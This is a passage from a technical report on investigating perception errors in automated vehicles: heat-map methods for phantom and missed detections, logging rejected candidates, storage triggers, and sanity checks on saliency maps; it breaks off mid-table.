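Lidar can provide a fairly direct check. A laser beam generally can't pass through a vehicle, so Woo, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *False Positive Removal for 3D Vehicle Detection with Penetrated Point Classifier*, treat a detected vehicle as false if there are laser returns from behind its box. On a standard driving benchmark, at the setting where the detector finds the most cars, this raised the share of detections that were correct by about 15 percentage points. There are exceptions, since Schinagl and colleagues point out that lidar can register a driver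 through a side window, but returns from well behind a box are good evidence that nothing solid was there.

Once the investigator knows what was in the scene, the brightest part of the map will usually fit one of these patterns:

| Brightest region | What it suggests | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A real object with the wrong label | The detector confuses two classes | That the object's own appearance caused the confusion, rather than its surroundings |
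| A lookalike, such as a reflection or poster | The detector accepts a person's outline without checking for a solid body | That other reflections or posters will have the same effect |
| Context outside the box | The detector learned to associate the surroundings with the class | That the context alone would cause a false alarm |
| Glare, a water drop or stray laser points | The sensor or the weather produced a false signal | That the sensor was defective, or that a better detector would have failed too |
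| No coherent region | Many weak cues added up, or the mask settings were unsuitable | That the detector responded to nothing in the image |

Mislabelled objects are the easiest to examine, because the engineer can make one map for the wrong label and another for the right one, then subtract one from the other. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a television that a detector had labelled "microwave", the difference highlighted the context around the television. In lidar data, Schinagl and colleagues traced errors to parts of the objects themselves. A detector reported a dumpster as a car, apparently because its top rear edge resembled a roof rail, and a trailer as a car because of its licence plate. A vehicle must still brake for a trailer in its path, so the wrong label may be harmless unless the planner uses the class to predict movement, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

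The detector responds to a lookalike in much the same way as to a real object. In *FFAM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the maps for many lidar detections and found that false positives produced patterns similar to those from correct detections. The false positives had about a third as many laser points around them, which suggests that the detector fills in familiar shapes from sparse data. Pedestrians made up about 12% of the correct detections and 35% of the false ones. These figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues also count a badly placed box on a real object as a false positive, so some of the similarity may come from real cars with slightly misplaced boxes.

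Context is probably the hardest pattern for a person to guess from the video. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often use parts of the image outside the object's box, such as ski poles to find skis or a tap to find the sink below it. To test whether D-RISE could expose a harmful association, they placed a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant in a training set and trained a detector on these images. When they then moved the dot onto empty background, the detector reported a hydrant that wasn't there, and the heat map highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that the heat map identified the cause, because they had planted it themselves, but a single bright dot is much easier to find than an association learned from thousands of ordinary street scenes.

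Schinagl and colleagues found a case in which a lidar detector reported objects in boxes that contained no laser points. They used maps to trace these detections to distinctive gaps in the returns from the ground nearby. An investigator who examined only the contents of the boxes would have missed these gaps.

Context can help a detector find pedestrians, so using it isn't necessarily a fault. Pedestrians stand at crossings more often than in the middle of a carriageway, and a detector that didn't use this pattern might miss more of them in poor light. If the map for the wet-road incident had highlighted the stripes, the engineers would still have had to check whether weakening the association between stripes and pedestrians would make the car miss real people.

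Sensor artefacts often show up over several frames. A water drop stays at the same place on the lens, so its bright patch should stay at the same place in the image while the street moves past. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) reports noticeable noise in about 16,000 of more than 82,800 lidar frames checked, mostly from rain, fog and dust. Some of the noise had no cause visible in the reference camera images and may have come from sunlight. The paper's automatic quality score also flagged many clean frames, usually because of vehicles passing close by, power lines or vegetation. A low score therefore doesn't establish that an artefact caused a particular false alarm.

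A map without a clear bright region may reflect its settings more than the detector. Andres and colleagues slid a small window across images from a robot workspace, hiding one patch at a time. This produced no explanation for people, who were large in the picture, presumably because the window never covered enough of them to affect the detection. With random masks, the maps generally became more accurate as the number of masks rose from 500 to 5,000, but results were mixed beyond that. Coarser masks highlighted a wider area around the object. The two datasets contained only 96 and 7 images, so the exact settings may not carry over to driving. Still, an engineer should try different mask sizes and numbers before concluding that a false alarm had no single cause.

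None of these patterns alone shows that the map is faithful to the detector. Checking that requires separate tests, such as removing the suspected cause and rerunning the model. The map also explains only the phantom box, not the planner's response to it.

### Gradient-based maps

Engineers who can access the inside of a model can produce a map without thousands of reruns. The simplest method, which *XC* (2022) describes and applies to lidar, computes the partial derivative of one output, such as the "pedestrian" score, with respect to every input value. A large derivative means that a tiny change in that value would noticeably change the score. The whole image needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

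A tiny change is a different test from hiding a region. When a detector is already very confident, a small change to any pixel may barely affect the score, even if removing the whole reflection would bring it down to nothing. Integrated gradients, another method that *XC* covers, deals with this by starting from a baseline such as a black image and blending in the real one step by step. For each pixel it computes:

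IG = (x − x′) × the average of ∂s/∂x along the path from x′ to x

Here x is the pixel's real value, x′ its value in the baseline, and s the score to explain. The result depends on the baseline, so the record has to include it.

Grad-CAM, a popular variant, traces gradients back only to an intermediate layer of the network and combines them with that layer's features. It was designed for models that give a whole image one label, and it can fail on detectors. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to the detector YOLOv3, it highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of the one they wanted to explain. On a busy street, such a map for a phantom pedestrian would also highlight the real ones.

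Petsiuk and colleagues reported better results for D-RISE than for Grad-CAM and plain gradients, but this comparison is dated because newer gradient methods explain individual boxes. Yamauchi and colleagues tested one of them, SSGrad-CAM++, on two detectors and two sets of everyday photographs. It beat D-RISE in every combination, in tests that add or remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the detection changes. Masking methods such as D-RISE test the detector directly, but this does not necessarily make them more accurate than gradient methods.

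The main reason to prefer masking is that an outside investigator usually can't compute gradients for a manufacturer's detector, though the manufacturer can. D-RISE would work if the manufacturer supplied a sealed copy of the model that accepts images and returns boxes with all their scores, but the investigator would still need proof that the copy matches the software in the car. Masking also works when gradients are unavailable for technical reasons, such as when a detector prepares its input with a step that has no usable derivative, as Schinagl and colleagues note for some lidar models.

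### On the vehicle or afterwards

D-RISE is too slow to run while driving. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks per image, which took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that number of masks, keeping up with a camera that records ten frames a second would require 50,000 extra detector runs every second.

Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) try to avoid most of this work with a method called IncX, described in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. IncX runs D-RISE once, on the first frame in which an object appears. A tracker then follows the object's box, and IncX shifts and stretches the old heat map to match. If the box moves 40 pixels to the left and grows by 10%, the map moves and grows by the same amounts.

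IncX then searches for a "sufficient explanation", a set of pixels that is enough on its own for the detector to report the object again. It hides every pixel whose brightness on the map is below a cut-off, runs the detector, and raises or lowers the cut-off depending on the result. In later frames it starts near the previous cut-off, so it needs only a few runs. This step is a useful safeguard because it tests the transferred map on the current frame.

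Calderón-Peña and colleagues compared IncX with D-RISE on recorded video from four driving datasets, using three detectors and an A100 processor. They describe IncX as two orders of magnitude faster, but their measurements vary widely:

| Dataset | D-RISE, seconds | IncX, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 45 to 171 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 37 to 161 times |
| KITTI | 40 to 129 | 2.2 to 4.2 | 16 to 60 times |
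| nuScenes | 95 to 226 | 14 to 39 | 6 to 9 times |
| VIPER | 114 to 277 | 10 to 28 | 9 to 12 times |

Only one of the twelve combinations reached a factor of 100. The times appear to be per frame, given how long D-RISE takes. If so, even the best result, 1.06 seconds, is about ten times too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second. The A100 is also a data-centre processor rather than a car's computer.

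The transferred maps were fairly close to maps that D-RISE computed from scratch for each frame, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The sufficient explanations agreed less well, with an average intersection over union between 0.33 and 0.71. The D-RISE maps in this comparison were coarse, with 1,000 masks and a grid of only 4 by 4 cells. Coarse maps are easier to match, and they would probably not separate the reflection clearly from the crossing just behind it.

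IncX is particularly weak on false alarms. It assumes that the object is rigid and doesn't rotate, and that the detector relies on much the same features from one frame to the next. A parked car more or less meets these conditions. But a reflection on wet asphalt changes shape as the automated vehicle approaches, and the detector might respond first to the reflection and a second later to the stripes of the crossing. The transferred map would keep highlighting the reflection. The check for sufficient pixels might not reveal the change, because IncX can lower the cut-off until the visible area includes the stripes.

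For most investigations, it makes more sense to store the frames and compute the maps later. The phantom pedestrian lasted for 14 frames. At the speeds Petsiuk and colleagues measured, full D-RISE maps for all of them would take between 16 and 40 minutes on one processor. That delay would be acceptable in a crash investigation, and the engineer could repeat the work with other masks or another method. Computing the maps on the vehicle would fix these choices before anyone knew what the investigation needed to find out.

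Storage is manageable if the vehicle keeps only the data from the moments around an alert. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6 megabytes. At ten frames a second, the 14 seconds of footage that the pending UN rules would cover would take up a little under 0.9 gigabytes per camera.

On-board explanations could still help select which data to keep. A gradient-based map takes so little computation that a car might produce one for every emergency braking request and upload the full frames when most of the map's weight lies outside the bounding box. Explaining every frame afterwards would take a lot of computation for a fleet. One hour of video from a single camera at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, and D-RISE would need 29 days to explain them at 70 seconds per frame. A company would have to select its cases or use the faster gradient methods.

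### Lidar, radar and combined sensors

A camera heat map only shows how a model used camera images. If a lidar detector caused the stop, the record needs to include a map of the laser points that influenced the detection.

Schinagl and colleagues adapted masking to lidar in a method called OccAM. It divides the space around the car into cubes with 20-centimetre edges and removes all the points from randomly chosen cubes. Distant objects return fewer laser points, so OccAM removes fewer of the distant cubes. Otherwise it would erase distant objects almost every time and reveal nothing about them. It runs the detector 3,000 times and compares the class, confidence, position, size and orientation of the resulting boxes with those of the original detection. This took about 50 seconds per scan on a desktop graphics card.

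FFAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead uses gradients and the lidar detector's internal features. In their tests, it concentrated on the object more clearly than OccAM, which marked many background points, especially in the larger scans of the Waymo dataset. Like most gradient methods, FFAM requires access to the detector's internals.

Lidar maps also show why an investigator can't use a similar detector in place of the one in the car. Schinagl and colleagues compared several models trained on the same data. PointPillars relied heavily on the strong reflections from licence plates, more than SECOND did. When they retrained PointPillars without reflectivity values, it relied more on the edges of cars. A map from the wrong model could therefore highlight a plate that had nothing to do with the false alarm.

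If a stray radar echo made the car brake, a camera heat map may highlight a harmless object and mislead investigators. In a system that merges several sensors, an engineer could first blank the camera, lidar and radar data in turn to find which one the detection depended on, then make a detailed map for that sensor. The engineer would still need to check the result, because a model that always received all three inputs during training may behave oddly when one is blank.

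## When an object was missed and no alert was raised, what is there to explain?

A vehicle that stores explanations only with its alerts stores nothing when it drives past a pedestrian it never reported. But the detector usually did something with that part of the image. It proposed boxes there, scored them and discarded them, and investigators can often explain the miss from these rejected candidates. The vehicle has to keep the candidates, or the frames from which an engineer can recompute them, and something other than an alert has to trigger the storage. (If the detector reported a hazard and the planner ignored it, there is an output to explain, so the problem is a different one.)

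### Where the detector lost the object

Miller and colleagues identify five "false negative mechanisms", each a way for one component of a detector to lose an object. Their algorithm starts from a box that a person has drawn around the missed object. It compares this box with the detector's refined boxes, which are the candidates after the detector has adjusted their edges. A box fits if its intersection over union with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. The algorithm checks the original proposals only if no refined box fits. It runs the tests below in order and stops at the first one that applies.

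| Mechanism | Test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier calibration | A refined box fits and scores at least 0.3 for the right class | Refined boxes and class scores from before the detector removes duplicates |
| Interclass classification | A refined box fits and scores at least 0.3 for a wrong class | The same, with scores for every class |
| Background classification | A refined box fits, but no class reaches 0.3 | The same |
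| Regressor | No refined box fits, but an original proposal did | Proposals from before the adjustment |
| Proposal process | No proposal fits either | The same |

Suppose an automated car passes very close to a pedestrian in a dark coat who is standing beside a parked van at dusk, and raises no alert. A reviewer finds her in the video and draws a box around her. Only one of the detector's refined boxes fits the reviewer's, with an overlap of 0.72. Its pedestrian score is 0.22, and no other class reaches 0.3. The first two tests fail and the third applies, so the mechanism is background classification. The detector located her fairly well, so improving how it places boxes would not help. Engineers might instead add training images of people in dark clothes in front of dark vehicles, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

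Such an analysis should use the vehicle's own thresholds. The detector in the wet-road incident reports only objects that score at least 0.5, so a pedestrian score of 0.40 would have been too low. With its standard threshold of 0.3, however, the algorithm would return "classifier calibration" for that score, which means that the detector recognised the pedestrian and then removed her box as a duplicate. The engineers would then look for the fault in the wrong step.

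Some of these mechanisms are more dangerous than others. In a classifier calibration failure, a badly placed box displaces a better one, but the car would probably still brake. In a group of people, however, the surviving box may belong to someone else, leaving one person undetected. Background classification is worse because it can leave no box where the person stands.

A log of final detections can't reliably separate these cases. Miller and colleagues compared their method with TIDE, an older tool that sorts errors using only the detector's output. TIDE put about 40% of the misses into categories that involve poor localisation (badly placed boxes), but the classifier caused most of these misses. Often a well-placed box had existed, but the classifier had scored it too low.

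Miller and colleagues ran the analysis on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, using COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and ExDark, a collection of low-light photographs from the internet. The shares of misses for the standard version of each detector were:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
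| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The first three rows are all classifier failures. On COCO, they together account for 77.5% of misses for Faster R-CNN and 94% for RetinaNet.

The mix of causes was different in images from robots. When a humanoid robot's camera recorded a person turning books, bottles and cups in front of it, confusion between classes was the main cause of misses, and its share was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO. In images from robots exploring underground, background classification caused 83% to 95% of misses. The underground detectors had different training data, so the conditions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company can't assume that its detector misses pedestrians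 for the same reasons on the road as on a benchmark.

These percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Miller and colleagues published them in 2022 for two detectors that were already several years old, and none of the four datasets consists of driving scenes. The procedure is still useful, and an engineer can apply it to any detector that starts from a grid of preset boxes.

### Logging rejected candidates

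How much a vehicle has to store for this depends heavily on the detector. If each of Faster R-CNN's 1,000 proposals is stored as 20 two-byte numbers (the original and refined box, an object score and eleven class scores), the full set takes 40 kilobytes per frame. That is less than 1% of an uncompressed camera image, so a car could keep all of it. RetinaNet's 163,206 boxes would take 4.6 megabytes per frame even with only 14 such numbers each, almost as much as the image.

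A manufacturer could save space by keeping only candidates that score above a cut-off such as 0.05. The log would then include the pedestrian who scored 0.22 but omit one who scored 0.02, which is the more worrying case. An investigator who finds no candidate in such a log can't tell whether the detector proposed no box or proposed one that scored below the cut-off, so the log has to state the cut-off. If the frames were also stored, an engineer could recover the complete set of candidates by rerunning the detector.

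### Newer detectors

Many recent detectors don't work this way. DETR, an early detector based on the transformer architecture, has no grid of preset boxes and no step that removes duplicates. It outputs a fixed number of boxes, usually 100, each with scores for every class and for "no object". Bird's-eye-view detectors, another common design in driving research, convert sensor data into a map seen from above and look for objects there. They can also miss a pedestrian by placing her features at the wrong distance.

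Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors to future work, and no equivalent five-way diagnosis seems to exist yet for transformer or bird's-eye-view models. Part of the method carries over to DETR. An engineer can compare all 100 predicted boxes with the true box and check whether any fits, whether it has the right class, and whether "no object" scored highest. The tests for the regressor and the proposal process have no direct counterpart, because DETR has no separate proposals.

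In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to run DETR's stages in reverse and reconstruct the image from each stage's output. The reconstructions lose detail and background from stage to stage. An investigator could look for the stage at which a missed pedestrian fades from the reconstructions. This would be much less exact than Miller and colleagues' tests, because the reversing networks make errors of their own and someone has to judge by eye whether a blurred shape is still a person.

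The closest recent counterpart to the five-way diagnosis concerns a detector for drones, not for road users. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) uses an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking full pictures. The paper sorts 15,215 misses by cause:

- 67.6% had a well-placed box whose score was too low
- 21.7% had only badly placed boxes
- 8.7% lost a good box when the detector removed duplicates
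- 2.0% had no overlapping candidate at all

Low scores dominate here too, despite the different sensor and design. In all 302 cases without a candidate, the camera had registered nothing inside the drone's true box. Drones that the detector found had at least 14 active pixels, and typically 232. The paper reasonably treats these 302 cases as a limit of the evidence rather than a failure of the detector. Investigators of a road incident should first check whether the sensor registered the object, because retraining won't help a detector find an object that left no signal.

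Other studies relate misses to the scene rather than to the detector's internal steps. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared camera and lidar detectors on pedestrians and found that all did better when more of the person was visible. Weather, time and location showed no strong correlation with misses. Such results can suggest possible causes to check, but they don't establish why a detector missed a particular person.

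### A heat map for a box that never existed

Petsiuk and colleagues point out that D-RISE, the masking method, also works for a missed object, because the target box need not come from the detector. The investigator supplies the corners of the true box, sets the probability of "pedestrian" to 1 and of every other class to 0, and runs the masks as usual.

Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient-based methods can't do this, because without a detection there is nothing to trace back from. That is true for someone who sees only the final output, but an engineer who has the rejected candidates could trace the 0.22 score of the rejected box back to the pixels.

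The match score can be misleading when the target is a missed object, because its cosine similarity ignores how high the class scores are. Suppose the pedestrian's box scored 0.22 for "pedestrian", 0.06 for "cyclist", 0.04 for "car" and 0.68 for "background". Without the background score, the similarity is 0.95, and multiplying by the overlap of 0.72 gives a match of 0.68. The box would count as a good match even though the detector rejected it. With the background score, the similarity falls to 0.31 and the match to 0.22. Investigators want to know why the box looked more like background than a pedestrian, but the first calculation mainly explains why it looked more like a pedestrian than a cyclist. They should therefore include the background score and note this choice in the record.

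When a detector missed a backpack, the map that Petsiuk and colleagues made for it still highlighted the straps. They conclude that the detector had learned to recognise the straps and that the failure probably came later, for example when it removed duplicates. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less so because Miller and colleagues traced only about 7% of misses to duplicate removal on COCO, the same dataset. The detector more likely gave the backpack a low score, and the candidate data would show whether it did.

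If the map shows no clear response anywhere, Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the detector never learned the necessary features. It is also possible that the sensor captured too little, the masks were too coarse for a small, distant person, or the software hid the low-scoring candidates. An engineer can test the sensor explanation by looking at the raw data, and the mask explanation by repeating the run with finer masks.

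A displaced response, where the bright region lies beside the missed object, is easy to misread because the best match under a mask may belong to a neighbouring object. If a second pedestrian stands close to the first, the map may show why the detector found the second one. Logging which candidate supplied each match would reveal this. If the matches do come from the right candidate, the detector was relying on the surroundings, perhaps on a kerb or a crossing.

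For a missed object, unlike a false alarm, an engineer can also ask whether something in the image held the score down. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) describes maps that mark the regions responsible for a missed detection. In the paper's examples, the causes were similar objects that the model had difficulty distinguishing and surroundings such as a corkboard. In the dusk example, an engineer could paint out the van and rerun the detector. If the pedestrian's score rose from 0.22 to 0.60, the van would have contributed to the miss.

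### When missed frames become dangerous

Detectors often miss objects in single frames, and most of these misses do no harm because the tracker keeps the object in place until it is detected again. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses a scenario from earlier work on safety cases in which an automated car approaches a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Elsewhere, the paper assumes 40 km/h and ten frames a second. At those values, fourteen missed frames last 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels almost 16 metres.

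These numbers are specific to one tracker and one scenario, but they show why the length of a run of misses matters more than the total number of misses. The tracker would never lose the stopped car if the detector missed every second frame, but the vehicle could hit it if the detector missed only 14 frames in an hour and those frames were consecutive.

Salvi and colleagues' risk estimate depends heavily on whether misses cluster in consecutive frames. In the conditions they considered suitable for driving, their detector missed a relevant car in about 23% of images. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of fourteen in a row would be roughly one in a billion. To be cautious, they instead assume that every missed stopped car leads to a crash. With one stopped car every 500 metres, this gives a crash rate of 0.00051 per frame, or about one every three minutes, which is far too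 high. The truth lies between these two assumptions, probably a long way from independence, because a car that is hard to see in one frame is usually still hard to see a tenth of a second later. The study scored individual images, so it couldn't measure how misses cluster, but a study using logs of consecutive frames could.

A larger simulation study suggests that most misses don't end in a collision. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and corrupted what the car perceived in about half of them. Deleting a vehicle from the car's perception multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, more than any other error they tested. But the odds without any error were only about 0.01, so more than nine in ten runs with a missed vehicle still ended without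 a crash. The car passed 1.4 metres closer to other traffic on average.

The odds of a collision also depended on which vehicle the car missed and for how long. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, whereas errors involving the third lowered them. Permanent errors raised the odds to 3.9 times normal, compared with 2.3 times for intermittent ones. These comparisons pool missed vehicles with other kinds of error and all come from a single junction, so the exact figures won't apply to other roads.

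### What should trigger storage

Each possible trigger catches some misses and lets others go:

| Trigger | Misses it can catch | Misses it lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or hard braking | Those that end in an impact or a late reaction | Those that end without either |
| Disagreement between sensors | Objects that one sensor's detector found and another's missed | Objects that both missed |
| Gap in detections | Objects found before and after the gap | Objects never found |
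| High object score without a detection | Objects that the detector noticed and then dismissed | Objects it never noticed |
| Later relabelling | Any object visible in the stored data | Objects in data the car did not keep |

Collisions and hard braking are the simplest triggers, and crash investigators need them, but they select only the worst outcomes. If real traffic resembles Nascimento and colleagues' junction at all, a fleet that stores data only after collisions would lose more than nine in ten of its serious misses. Hard braking adds cases in which the detector found the object late or a human driver intervened, but it wouldn't add the pedestrian at dusk, because the car never reacted to her.

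Comparing sensors catches more. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same scenes and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects in the driving dataset nuScenes. Both found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. A disagreement trigger would therefore catch about half of the objects that at least one detector missed. It does much better close to the car, where misses are most urgent:

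| Distance | Only one detector found it | Neither found it | Share of misses a disagreement would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10 to 30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30 to 50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 28% |

Vulnerable road users were more likely than cars to be missed by both detectors. This happened for 37% of pedestrians and 46% of bicycles, compared with 23% of cars. Cao and colleagues stress that these results depend on the two detectors used. A better pair would miss fewer objects.

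Frequent disagreement between detectors is the bigger practical problem. The nuScenes frames contain about 31 labelled objects each, so there would be almost ten disagreements per frame, not counting either detector's false alarms. A usable trigger would have to ignore most of them, for example by requiring that the object be in or near the car's path and that the disagreement last several frames. Salvi and colleagues' scenario suggests requiring fewer frames than it takes before the tracker stops tracking the object, so fewer than nine in their case. A car whose model merges sensor data before detecting objects would also need to run separate detectors just for this comparison.

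A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes monitors that combine many consistency checks and, in one version, look for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. If the camera's list of obstacles conflicts with both lidar and radar, while lidar and radar agree with each other, a single camera fault explains all the results. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, the monitors typically took less than five milliseconds and could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The stored results of such checks would give an investigator a useful first indication of which module to examine.

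Using only its cameras, a vehicle can look for gaps in its detections over time. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) used a tracker to predict where a car seen in earlier frames should now be, and treated a missing detection there as a possible error. It made the same comparison between the left and right images of a stereo camera, which look almost alike but don't always produce the same detections. Because trackers drift and detectors report objects that aren't there, a second model, trained only on scenes from a video game, classified which gaps were real misses. On real recordings, it identified real misses with an average precision of 0.87 to 0.94 for gaps over time and 0.77 to 0.88 for stereo, where 1 is perfect.

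The two comparisons mostly found different errors. With the best of three detectors, the first flagged 1,335 misses and the second 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both. A fleet with stereo cameras should therefore use both comparisons. However, the precision figures cover only the gaps the system examined, not the misses it overlooked. As Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, the system can't find an object that the detector never detects, and the pedestrian at dusk may well be one.

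For such objects, the rejected candidates could act as a trigger. Detectors like Faster R-CNN compute objectness in a first stage, before the classifier decides what the object is. In all the background classification failures that Miller and colleagues examined, this first stage had correctly picked out the object. They suggest treating a region with high objectness and no final detection as a possible miss. They didn't test how many false leads this would produce. There could be many, because street scenes are full of objects, such as bins, signs and shop displays, that the detector is right not to report.

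Researchers have also trained separate models to predict misses. *LFA* (2026) labels a training frame as an error if the detector missed even one object, because average accuracy scores can hide a single miss. This criterion suits a safety application, but a busy street could trigger it almost continuously. If a detector missed 5% of objects independently, about 40% of frames with ten objects would contain a miss.

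Salvi and colleagues' monitor predicts misses from outside conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur. Its rules are easy to read, and they flag, for example, dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The monitor performed poorly as a trigger. It caught none of the hazardous misses in the study's own results, although Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors. A neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but also raised a warning on 77% of images where nothing hazardous had happened. Hazardous misses were rare in the test, probably about a dozen images, so the comparison is rough. The monitor's poor result does fit the finding in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* that weather and time of day correlate only weakly with missed pedestrians.

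Later relabelling is the only one of these options that can find an object every detector in the car missed. People, or a larger model without time limits, go through stored recordings and mark what was there. They can also use later frames, where a shape that was ambiguous at 40 metres becomes obvious at 10 metres. The work is slow and expensive, and Ramanagopal and colleagues designed their system largely to avoid it. It also depends on what the car kept. If a fleet uploads only the seconds around collisions and disagreements, labellers will never see the pedestrian at dusk. The fleet therefore also has to choose some recordings at random, including from drives on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

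## How can an investigator check that an explanation is true of the model?

An investigator can change the suspected cause in the recorded scene and run the same model version again. If a heat map highlights a reflection but the detector still reports a pedestrian after an engineer paints the reflection out, the map was wrong or left out another cause. Engineers can rule out some maps earlier with an easier test, in which they randomize the model's learned weights and make the map again. If the map looks the same as before, it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

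### Maps that trace edges

A heat map can look convincing because it outlines the objects in the image, which a program can do without any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, and found that some looked strikingly similar. On the wet-road frame, a heat map that resembled edge-detector output would trace the bright border of the reflection and look plausible.

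Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to catch such maps. In the weight test, engineers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and make a new map after each step. In the label test, they shuffle the labels of the training images, train another network on them, and compare its maps with the original network's. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that stays the same after either change is useless for finding out why a model made a mistake.

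| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Grad-CAM | The maps changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The maps looked similar, but their positive and negative values changed |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It failed the test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

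Integrated gradients is harder to assess. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the learned weights in several blocks of layers had been replaced with random ones. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so outlines from the input image can appear in the map. But when Adebayo and colleagues compared the signed values, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began. An explanation record should therefore keep the signed values, because a coloured overlay often shows only their size.

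Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that these results may be due to the choice of images. Many of the test images showed a single object, such as a handwritten digit on an empty background. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The maps before and after scrambling would then look alike even if the method worked properly.

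Yona and Greenfeld tested this with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one of the two objects determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects in an untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one, so this time it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful map has to depend on the model, but they object that the test may be too weak to show which of several methods is better.

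The evidence consists of simple artificial tasks and maps that the researchers judged by eye. It shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but not that the method is reliable. Street scenes contain many objects, so they are more like the paired photographs than the digits, and the weight test should be fairer on them. If a map of the incident's own frames barely changes when engineers randomize the detector's weights, they have good reason to discard it. A change shows only that the map has some connection to the model.

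### Randomisation tests on object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to three detectors. They tried guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. They then scored how the maps changed on six visual criteria, such as whether the scrambled detector's map still traced edges. The highest possible score was 7:

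| Detector | Guided backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. This is plausible but rests on only 15 images. The results for the two detectors also aren't quite comparable, because guided backpropagation discards negative values at units called ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there the method reduces to something like plain gradients. A numerical measure of image similarity supported the low score for guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, where the maps kept a checkerboard pattern after scrambling. Padmanabhan and colleagues are inconsistent about what counts as a pass. They write at one point that every method passed the weight test, but their conclusion lists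 only EfficientDet-D0 as passing.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and all the methods passed. The heat maps for a chain changed substantially, while those for some other objects changed only in intensity and texture. The researchers therefore suggest testing each class separately. A manufacturer that has checked its heat maps for cars still needs to check them for pedestrians and cyclists.

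Neither study tested D-RISE. Masking methods calculate their maps from the model's outputs, so scrambling the weights would almost certainly change the map, and passing the test would be weak evidence that the method is faithful. Yamauchi and colleagues ran the weight test on VX-CODE, using 100 detections by DETR. The rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling was close to zero (−0.03 to −0.01). *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a more general framework for assessing and reporting AI explanations, also uses weight randomisation to check fidelity. It warns that engineers have to compare the maps rather than rely on the model's accuracy. Scrambling lowers accuracy whichever explanation method they use, so a fall in accuracy could make an unfaithful method look faithful.

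More recent results suggest that explanations may be less reliable when the model itself is wrong. Yamauchi and colleagues used an insertion test, which adds the highlighted parts to a blank image in order of importance and measures how quickly the original detection returns. A score of 1 is perfect. Their results for DETR on everyday photographs were:

| Method | Confident detections | Detections with the wrong class | Detections with a misplaced box |
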